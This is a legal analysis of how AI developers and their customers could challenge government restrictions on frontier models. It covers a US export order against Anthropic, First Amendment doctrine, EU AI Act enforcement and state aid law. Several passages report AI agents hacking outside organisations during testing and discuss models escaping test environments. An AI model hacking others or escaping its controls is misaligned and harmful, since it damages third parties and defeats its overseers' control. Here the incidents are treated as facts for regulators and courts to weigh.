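Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because AI was advancing too fast for the company to recover lost ground. Legion asked the court to set the order aside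 and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

The government could have questioned Legion's standing because the order was addressed to Anthropic, but the order specifically barred people like Legion's Canadian developers, and Anthropic was plainly going to obey it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge vehicle emission rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules predictably reduced fuel sales. The order affected Legion at least as directly. Legion's American staff had a slightly weaker claim, since Anthropic had cut them off only because it had no way to check nationality.

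Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act had to overcome the exemption for export controls, and *Changji Esquel* binds the court where Legion sued. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute forbids the president to restrict. But Lutnick's letter relied on the export statute, so this argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on emergency powers. Legion's remaining claim was that answering a customer's question is not an export. This is a good argument, but the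 court could have required Legion to show that Commerce's contrary view was clearly unlawful.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, describes the issue as whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

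Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a case just by withdrawing the challenged action, unless it shows that it cannot reasonably be expected to take that action again. When Lutnick first relaxed the controls, he expressly kept the power to tighten them again. But as a small company, Legion had little reason to pay for a test case once its software worked.

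### Code as speech: Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s the government used export law to control encryption software, and programmers fought it with free speech claims. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review.

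*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger group never ruled.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing source code without a licence, but required one for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government may regulate what code makes computers do, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

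These cases most help a developer who wants to publish a model's training code, which people write and read. Weights are harder to classify. They are more like object code, because nobody writes them line by line and a reader sees only a huge table of numbers. A developer could answer that researchers study and modify published weights to learn how models work. A court might well accept that publishing weights is partly expressive, but it would probably still allow controls aimed at what the weights can do, provided that the government could show a real danger and the controls were not much broader than necessary.

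Bernstein and Junger offer little support for a challenge to limits on hosted access. The plaintiffs in those cases wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. A developer would instead have to argue that the order restricts the answers its model gives. That argument depends on whether a model's output is speech, which is unresolved.

The encryption controls eventually failed for practical reasons too, because similar software became available around the world. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* notes that governments have more control over hosted models, because the provider can switch off access and running a frontier model usually takes a data centre.

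### Prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Licensing systems raise the same concern. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed a state to require approval for films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend any ban and carried the burden of proof.

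If a model's answers are speech, the June order had nearly every fault that *Freedman* was meant to prevent. It blocked all answers in advance and lasted "until further notice", without stating a standard for approval. But many of the people it targeted could not have challenged it under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. The best challengers would have been foreign residents of the United States, and perhaps Americans who wanted to share the model's answers with colleagues abroad.

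Judges are also cautious when a restraint concerns weapons. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export controls on files for 3D-printed guns, citing the public interest in national security without deciding whether the files were protected speech. A court could likewise have refused to suspend the June order, although evidence that eight other models could write the same exploit code would have weakened the government's case.

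### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of powerful models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release so that officials can test a model's cyber capabilities. The government will use benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) warns that the benchmarks may be classified, in which case a developer might not know exactly what would make its model qualify.

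The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because the government has shown that it can impose export controls overnight. Anthropic had shown officials its models before releasing them, but this cooperation did not protect the company.

Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*. OpenAI agreed but said such reviews were not sustainable, Axios reports. As with the partial return of Mythos 5, officials would decide which customers could use the model, but OpenAI had received no formal order that it could challenge.

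### What a company can challenge after agreeing

A voluntary arrangement is hard to challenge in court. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows challenges only to final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none. A company that agrees to a request may also struggle to prove that the government, rather than its own business judgment, caused the delay.

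OpenAI's best claim would be coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraint. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not threaten companies with regulation to suppress someone else's speech. OpenAI could point to what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it would need evidence that officials threatened it with the same treatment. It would also have to persuade the court that releasing a model is speech.

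A signed agreement weakens the company's position. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without first submitting it to the agency, as he had promised to do. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book revealed classified information. A court might be less willing to enforce a promise that a software company made to end a shutdown, because Snepp had accepted his duty in return for a job with access to secrets.

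Anthropic's published promises do not look like a contract of that sort. The company could probably stop giving early access and challenge any penalty that followed. Challenging the June order would be harder now, since the company has its models back and no continuing injury. Customers are in a better position because they never agreed to anything. If a developer and the government settled on a list of approved users, a company left off the list could sue officials, arguing that they had made the choice.

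### A mandatory licence for frontier releases

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule under existing export law requiring a licence before anyone releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department would refuse the licence if the model gave substantial help with cyberattacks. A developer wants to offer a finished model through a website to customers in the United States and abroad.

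The developer's best argument would be that Commerce has no power over sales to Americans. Selling a service to a citizen in Ohio is not an export on any ordinary reading, so this claim might succeed even under the severe test in *Changji Esquel*. The rule would also govern a whole industry permanently, so the requirement of clear permission from Congress would be more relevant than it was to the June order. The developer could add that Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, though the president could amend the order.

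Commerce could avoid much of this by requiring a licence only for foreign users. The developer would then have to persuade a court that hosted access is clearly not an export, and it could not challenge the rule as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the developer could not check users' nationality, the narrower rule would still keep its model from Americans, as the June order did.

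If Congress enacted the same licence by statute, developers could no longer argue that Commerce lacked the power to impose it. They could still challenge the statute under the Constitution and contest individual refusals. If Congress left ordinary court review in place, a developer would have a better claim against an unfair refusal than Anthropic had in June. Commerce would have to give reasons and address contrary evidence, such as tests showing that models already on the market are just as dangerous.

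| Claim | Commerce rule under export law | Licence passed by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lacks power | Strong for American users, uncertain for foreign users | Very weak if the statute is clear |
| A refusal is arbitrary | Barred by the exemption | Available unless Congress excludes it |
| The licence is a prior restraint | Serious if officials have wide discretion | Weaker with clear standards, deadlines and court review |
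| The developer had no fair hearing | Depends on the procedure Commerce chooses | Weak if the statute guarantees notice and a hearing |

Congress would still have to draft the licence carefully to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. A licence based on how well a developer protects its weights from theft could qualify for the same treatment. A refusal based on a model's dangerous answers looks more like a judgment about content. Congress would therefore be wise to include a short deadline and a fast route to court, since a developer could lose much of a model's commercial life while waiting for a ruling.

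Legislation has some support in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's authority, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Nathaniel Moran in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Anthropic might not oppose a licence with proper safeguards, since Amodei called, days before the June order, for a power to block dangerous models. A developer that publishes its weights would be more likely to challenge a licence requirement. It would have a better speech claim because, like Bernstein, it wants to give its work to the public. Being refused a licence would also hurt it more, because it could not satisfy officials by limiting access to approved customers.

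## Technology companies in European courts

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a frontier model off the market, a power that Congress has only debated. No court has reviewed such an order. The closest precedents are cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces. So far, technology companies have won in European courts when an authority used the wrong procedure or lacked jurisdiction, and have lost when they argued that the rules themselves were excessive.

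### The fees that Meta and TikTok challenged

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them, and each platform's share depends on its number of users. Platforms counted their users in different ways, so for the 2023 fees the Commission made its own estimates using data from two outside firms. It attached a description of its method to each company's fee decision.

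Meta and TikTok each asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a Commission decision, and the court ruled for both on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), it accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, but held that the DSA required the method to be set out in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements a statute. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can object to it. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions.

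The companies did not get their money back. The court annulled the decisions but kept them in effect until the Commission could replace them, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It did so because it had found no error in the duty to pay, and because immediate refunds to these and other platforms might have left the Commission without money to supervise them.

A Commission spokesperson first said the Commission would use the 12 months to adopt the missing act, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But the Commission then appealed both rulings, filing the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The 12 months cannot start while the appeals continue. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists nine further fee cases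 and states that every platform paid its 2025 fee on time, for a total of almost €55 million. In the newer cases, the companies also challenge the use of group-wide profits in the calculation, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

Developers could use the same argument under the AI Act, which allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk only by delegated act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but no delegated act contains that figure. If the Commission fined a small developer mainly on the basis of that figure, the developer could argue that the Commission had again made a general rule in the wrong form. The Commission would answer that the figure is only indicative.

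### Zalando and Amazon

Zalando and Amazon challenged their designation as very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and lost. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the Act. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users. Zalando wanted to count only those who had seen other sellers' products, but it could not tell them apart from the rest. The General Court therefore let the Commission count everyone, as Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* explains. An AI developer with poor records of its training runs could have a similar problem if it disputed the Commission's estimate of the computing power it used.

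Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users but argued that the DSA's threshold breached its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, equal treatment and freedom of expression. The court rejected the challenge on 19 November 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*). The judges agreed that the DSA's duties interfere with Amazon's business. But legislators have wide discretion, and the court found no obvious error in their view that very large online shops can create systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products.

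This ruling helps the Commission defend the AI Act's computing threshold, which also uses size as a rough measure of danger. The AI Act is more flexible than the DSA in one respect, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may still try to show that the model poses no systemic risks.

The ruling also suggests that European courts are less hostile to disclosure duties than American courts are. The DSA requires Amazon to publish a searchable database of the advertisements it carries. An American court might have applied strict scrutiny, but the General Court weighed Amazon's rights against the public interest in transparency. A developer would probably find the AI Act's required summary of training content harder to defeat than xAI has found California's version. Amazon has appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*,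 and Zalando said it would.

### Amazon's attempt to suspend its duties

An action in the EU courts does not suspend the contested measure. To have it suspended, the applicant must ask for interim relief and show that it has a serious legal argument and risks serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge then weighs the interests on each side.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission* describes Amazon's request that the General Court suspend two duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA): publishing an advertising database and offering recommendations not based on profiling. In September 2023 the court's president suspended only the database duty. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, lifted the suspension. He accepted that Amazon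 had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm by publishing the data. But he found that a suspension could delay the DSA's aims for years, and that Amazon had not shown that publication would threaten its survival or long-term development.

Interim relief is therefore harder to get in European courts than in an American speech case. Amazon met two of the conditions for it but still had to comply for 20 months before it got a judgment.

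### X's €120 million fine

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising database did not work properly and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine* reports that X and Elon Musk filed separate actions in February 2026. As far as public reporting shows, the General Court had not ruled by early December.

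The Commission held several companies and Musk personally liable, and it based the fine on the worldwide turnover of either X's holding company or all the businesses Musk ultimately controls. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), which announces an application to support X, argues that this ignores the legal separation between companies and their owners. If the Commission wins on this point, it could try to count an owner's other businesses when it fines an AI developer under the AI Act.

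X has meanwhile begun to comply. According to datalawgy's newsletter *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the advertising database and give eligible researchers free access to data.

The Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in 2026, according to the same newsletter. This case is closer to what a frontier developer might face, because the fine was for assessing and reducing risks badly. Among other faults, AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review illegal products, and its assessment contained no quantitative measures. The AI Act imposes a similar duty, so the Commission could fine a developer for doing a risk assessment poorly.

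### OpenAI's appeal in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The regulator accused the company of training its models on personal data without a legal basis, explaining its data use poorly, failing to check users' ages and not reporting a March 2023 data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

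The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that OpenAI had raised ten grounds, but the court decided only the first, which concerned the Garante's jurisdiction.

When ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024, while Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was investigating, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Authority over the case had therefore passed to the Irish regulator before the Garante imposed the fine.

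PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in privacy enforcement. The criticism is fair, since a company under investigation can change its regulator by reorganising its business. OpenAI could reply that a single lead authority protects companies from 27 decisions that might contradict each other. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, so other developers cannot rely on the ruling to defend that practice.

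A developer could not use this tactic against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces them throughout the EU.

### Four ways to challenge the AI Act

An annulment action against the AI Act is no longer possible. Challengers must file within two months of a law's publication, plus some extra days under the court's rules. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so the deadline passed in early October 2024. The "AI Omnibus", a 2026 law that amended the Act, opened a new period only for the provisions it changed. These include a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

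A developer that sued within the deadline would probably still have failed. A company can challenge a statute only if the statute is of direct and individual concern to it. Direct concern means that the statute changes the company's legal position and leaves no one a choice about how to apply it. Individual concern is much harder to show. In *Plaumann* (1963), an importer of clementines could not challenge a decision about the duty on them, because anyone could have gone into the same business. Similarly, anyone with enough money could train a model above the AI Act's threshold, even if only a few companies do.

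A developer can avoid this problem by waiting for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model. It then has two months and ten days from notification to bring an annulment action. The court can cancel, reduce or increase fines imposed under the AI Act.

In that action, the developer can add a plea of illegality, an argument that the decision is invalid because the general rule behind it is invalid. The developer can do this even after the deadline for challenging the general rule has passed, and doesn't have to show individual concern. Amazon used this plea against the DSA's threshold in the case about its own designation. The Commission, the Council and a consumer group argued the case was inadmissible, but the court rejected their objections, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026).

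The fourth route is a reference from a national court. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court of Justice held that only the EU courts can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who doubts that a law is valid has to refer the question to the Court of Justice. A developer might get a reference by suing a customer that cancelled a contract because of the AI Act. But under *TWD* (1994), a company that clearly could have challenged a Commission decision directly, and missed the deadline, cannot challenge it later in a national court.

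| Route | Available now? | Main obstacle | If the challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment action against the AI Act | No, since October 2024 | Individual concern | The provision is void for everyone |
| Annulment action against a decision | Yes, once the Commission issues one | The decision must have binding effects | The decision is void |
| Plea of illegality | Yes, as part of that action | Legislators' wide discretion | The rule does not apply in that case |
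| Reference from a national court | Yes, in a genuine dispute | The judge must think a reference necessary | The provision is invalid, in practice for everyone |

### The Commission's powers and its first investigation

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that starts with information requests. In practice, the office prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance.

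Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. It is unclear whether a developer could challenge such a request in court. Under EU competition law, a company cannot challenge a simple request, because it does not have to answer. But the AI Act allows fines for ignoring a request, so a developer could argue that the request is binding.

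In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Public reporting showed no fine, withdrawal order or court case by early December.

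Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from test environments, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The companies' best argument is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an escaped model may never have been on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use.

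The Commission's argument is strongest if the model was already on sale in the EU when the incident happened, because the exclusion would then be hard to apply. If the model was unreleased, the Commission might argue that it was a version of a product already on the market. A court would have to decide how much a developer must change a model before it counts as a new one.

### Evidence of risk: Pfizer and Bayer

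EU law expressly recognises a precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before a harm is proved. The courts developed it in cases about food, medicines and chemicals, and they have not yet applied it to an AI model.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to speed growth. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make related human medicines useless. The court upheld the ban, even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk.

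The judges said that an authority does not have to wait until a risk's "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent. But it may not act on mere conjecture or demand zero risk, which no product could meet. It needs a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. An authority may reject its experts' advice, but it must give reasons at the same scientific level. The Council had done so by relying on other findings in the committee's report, studies by national and international bodies, and new research in rats.

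*Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021) concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. In 2013 the European Commission restricted products it had approved, after the EU's food safety agency found some high risks and many gaps in the data. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions. It accepted that an authority cannot be expected to complete an exhaustive risk assessment when the science is uncertain, and that it does not have to wait for ongoing studies before acting.

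Courts also ask whether a precautionary measure is proportionate. The measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and its burden must not be out of proportion to its benefit. Judges usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate, because the choice is partly political and scientific. In *Pfizer*, the court noted that farmers could raise animals without the antibiotic, and that protecting human health could justify even large losses for a company.

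But authorities must assess the likely effects of a restriction before imposing it. On the same day in 2018 that the General Court ruled against Bayer, it largely ruled for another chemical company, BASF, over restrictions on the insecticide fipronil. The Commission had not assessed what those restrictions would cost or what would happen if it did nothing. The court did not require a long study.

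### The legal-basis objection

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. In the first *Tobacco Advertising* case (2000), Germany used this limit to defeat a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The directive relied on the EU's power to improve the internal market, because the treaties did not let the EU harmonise national health laws directly.

The Court of Justice held that this power does not let the EU regulate the market in general. A law passed under it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or significant distortions of competition. A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines might meet this test, since magazines cross borders and national rules differed. A ban on advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in hotels did not help trade in those products. The court annulled the whole directive because it could not separate the valid parts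 from the rest. In 2003 legislators passed a narrower ban, which the court upheld in 2006.

The AI Act relies mainly on the same internal market power. A developer could argue that the Act's real purpose is to prevent disasters, but this would probably fail. The court accepted in *Tobacco Advertising* that an internal market law can also pursue public health, and companies sell AI models across borders far more than they sell the hotel ashtrays covered by the advertising ban in that case. If each EU country set its own safety tests, developers might need 27 approvals for one model.

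The objection is stronger against duties that cover a model before anyone sells it. If the Commission interprets the AI Act as covering every internal experiment, a developer could argue that an unreleased model is not traded. The Commission would reply that the experiments produce the models that later reach the market, and that different national rules on development would also distort competition. A court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the Act more narrowly.

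### An order to withdraw a frontier model

Suppose the Commission's tests show that a model can guide an amateur through most steps of making a biological weapon, and the Commission orders the developer to withdraw the model from the EU. This release restriction is addressed to the developer, which can therefore bring an annulment action without proving individual concern.

Under *Pfizer*, careful tests with a plausible link to real attacks should be enough evidence for the Commission to act, even if some experts disagreed. The Commission would not have to show that anyone had tried to build a weapon. It would need to compare the model with search engines, textbooks and rival models to show how much danger the model adds. The AI Act allows the Commission to require risk reduction if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Act states no separate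 standard for a withdrawal, and the developer would argue that a harsher measure requires at least as much evidence.

An order based on the fear that a model might escape human control would be harder to defend. The hacking incidents of 2026 give that fear some factual basis, at least for agents that attack other computers, but they are weaker evidence that a particular model could cause a catastrophe. The Commission would need test results for that model or a closely related one, and an explanation of how the behaviour seen in the tests could lead to serious harm.

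Proportionality would probably be the developer's best substantive argument. The developer could offer to block dangerous biology questions, restrict some features to approved laboratories or let the Commission monitor misuse. The AI Act lets the Commission make such commitments legally binding instead of withdrawing the model. The Commission would have to explain why these commitments were not enough, for example because its testers had repeatedly bypassed the filters. If equally dangerous rival models stayed on sale, the developer could also argue that withdrawing one model would barely reduce the risk.

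The Commission could lose more easily on procedure. EU law requires it to give reasons, disclose its main evidence and normally hear the company first. The June 2026 American order against Anthropic would have been very hard to defend under these rules. In a real emergency the Commission could shorten the hearing, but it would still need to give reasons that a court could check. Given the fipronil ruling, it should also record how the withdrawal would affect the hospitals, businesses and researchers that use the model.

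A developer that wins on procedural grounds might still have to wait before it can sell its model again. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice found that the EU had frozen a terrorism suspect's assets without a fair hearing, but it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the Council could correct the fault. A court might likewise leave a ban on a model in place temporarily if the evidence of danger looked sound.

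The developer would also need interim relief, because Amazon and Zalando each waited more than two years for a judgment. Courts rarely accept lost sales as the irreparable harm required for such relief unless the losses threaten a company's survival or permanently destroy its market position. Most leading developers earn much of their revenue outside Europe, so they would struggle to show either. The judge refused Pfizer's request for a suspension because public health outweighed the company's losses. A developer that expected the same answer would have good reason to offer the Commission binding commitments and release a safer version.

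## State aid claims against rules that favour competitors

EU state aid law gives a company a possible argument when a safety rule exempts its rivals, because a business that avoids a cost benefits much as it would from a grant. If a member state made large developers pay for yearly safety tests but exempted small ones, a large developer could argue that the exemption was unlawful state aid. The argument usually fails unless the exemption costs the state money, and winning rarely frees the claimant from the rule. The main precedents concern taxis and energy, not AI.

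### The elements of state aid

In *Prestige and Limousine* (2023), the Court of Justice listed four conditions for state aid, all of which a claimant must establish. The measure must involve intervention by the state or through state resources, be capable of affecting trade between member states, give the recipient a selective advantage, and distort or threaten to distort competition. The measure must also be attributable to the state, which depends on whether public authorities helped to adopt it, as Lexxion's *State Control* explains.

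State resources include money that the state gives up as well as money it spends. But the claimant has to show a sufficiently direct link between the rival's advantage and a loss, or a concrete risk of one, to the public budget. An advantage is selective if it favours some businesses over others in a comparable legal and factual position, given the aim of the measure. The conditions on trade and competition are easy to meet, since the claimant only has to show that the measure is likely to affect them. Developers sell AI models throughout the EU, so their claims would rarely fail on this point.

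A member state must notify the Commission of new aid and wait for approval before granting it. A competitor can complain to the Commission, and can also ask a national court to stop aid that the state never notified.

### When a regulatory advantage uses state resources

A German law of 1990 made electricity suppliers buy renewable power produced in their area at a minimum price above its real value. For wind power, the minimum was 90% of the average price customers paid for electricity. The extra cost to one regional supplier, Schleswag, rose from 5.8 million marks in 1991 to an estimated 111.5 million in 1998. PreussenElektra, a larger company that had to reimburse part of this cost, sued to recover 500,000 marks.

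In *PreussenElektra AG v Schleswag AG* (2001), the Court of Justice accepted that the law gave wind producers an "undeniable advantage" but found no state aid, because private companies bore the cost. Lower profits at those companies might reduce the state's tax receipts, but the Court treated that as a normal side effect of regulation. A safety duty that raises costs for large developers helps their exempt rivals in a similar way, and costs the state no more than that law did.

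The Dutch government limited nitrogen oxide emissions from about 250 large industrial facilities. A facility that emitted less than its limit could sell credits, and one that emitted more could buy them to avoid a fine. The Court held in *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2011) that this was state aid, because the government had given away valuable, tradable rights that it could have sold or auctioned, and had also given up possible fines.

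The scheme covered only facilities above a certain capacity, and the Netherlands had argued that large polluters were a special case. The Court ruled that an environmental aim did not by itself justify the cut-off. The Netherlands could still keep the scheme, because the Commission had already approved it as compatible with EU law and asked only for annual reports. A state can therefore keep a policy that a court has ruled is state aid.

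An exemption from safety testing is closer to the German law than to the Dutch one, because a small developer cannot sell its exemption. The Dutch case would be more relevant if a government created tradable permits to train large models and gave them to chosen companies for free.

Later rulings on electricity have made state resources harder to prove. According to White & Case's *A more restrictive approach to State resources*, the Court ruled for Germany in March 2019 over a newer renewable energy surcharge because nobody had shown that the state could dispose of the money. Lexxion's *The State Can Confer an Advantage without Committing State Resources* reports that a purchase obligation also does not involve state resources merely because network operators pass its cost on to their customers.

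### London's bus lanes

London lets its traditional black cabs use most bus lanes at rush hour but fines minicabs, which passengers must book in advance, for doing the same. Eventech, a subsidiary of the minicab company Addison Lee, used the lanes anyway and was fined more than £180,000. It argued that black cabs got free use of public infrastructure and immunity from fines. A parking adjudicator and the High Court rejected the claim, and the Court of Appeal referred it to the Court of Justice.

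The Court of Justice ruled in January 2015 that London's policy of letting taxis use bus lanes did not appear to be state aid. London did not run the lanes as a business, so it gave up no revenue by letting taxis in. It also gave up no fines, because taxis were allowed in the lanes and never owed any. A court would probably reach the same conclusion if a large developer complained that its small rivals were immune from fines.

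The Court also thought that the two kinds of taxi were not comparable. Only black cabs may pick up passengers in the street. They must be wheelchair accessible and charge metered fares, and their drivers must pass an exam on London's streets, which can take two to four years of study. The Court formally left the final decision to the Court of Appeal, as Competition Bulletin (2015) notes, but its guidance gave that court little to decide.

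Critics found the ruling too generous to the city. Erika Szyszczak, in Lexxion's *Black Cabs in London Retain ‘Exclusive’ Rights to Drive in Bus Lanes*, objects that taxis use publicly funded infrastructure commercially, to their competitors' disadvantage. Parret and van Heezik (2018), in *Eventech, the Selectivity of a Bus Lines Policy*, add that the Court hardly tested whether the policy was necessary, and that a measure less harmful to competition might have worked. Both criticisms are reasonable, since the Court accepted that access to the lanes had economic value. They would be stronger against a government that gave selected AI companies free use of an expensive public asset.

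### Barcelona's cap on ride-hailing

Barcelona's metropolitan authority restricted ride-hailing more severely in 2018. Companies with a national licence needed a second one for the city, and the authority allowed at most one ride-hailing licence for every 30 taxi licences. With 10,523 taxi licences in force, the limit was about 350 cars. Prestige and Limousine was one of 15 companies, some linked to international platforms, that asked a Catalan court to annul the regulation.

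The Court of Justice quickly rejected the state aid argument. The cap protected taxi drivers from competition, but nothing in the case file indicated that it gave them public money, relieved them of a charge or cost the authority anything.

A claim based on freedom of establishment, the right of businesses to set up in another member state, need not involve state resources. The claimant only has to show that a national rule makes it harder or less attractive to set up there. The state must then show that the rule serves an important public interest and is proportionate.

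The authority wanted to keep taxis profitable, but the Court held that a purely economic aim cannot justify such a restriction. Managing traffic and protecting the environment were acceptable aims, but the Spanish government told the Court that it knew of no study of how ride-hailing cars affected either. The Court suggested milder measures, such as limits on ride-hailing at certain hours or emission limits for vehicles. It concluded that EU law ruled out the cap unless the authority could justify it before the Catalan court. The second licence could stand if the authority used objective criteria, announced them in advance and did not repeat checks that the national licence already covered.

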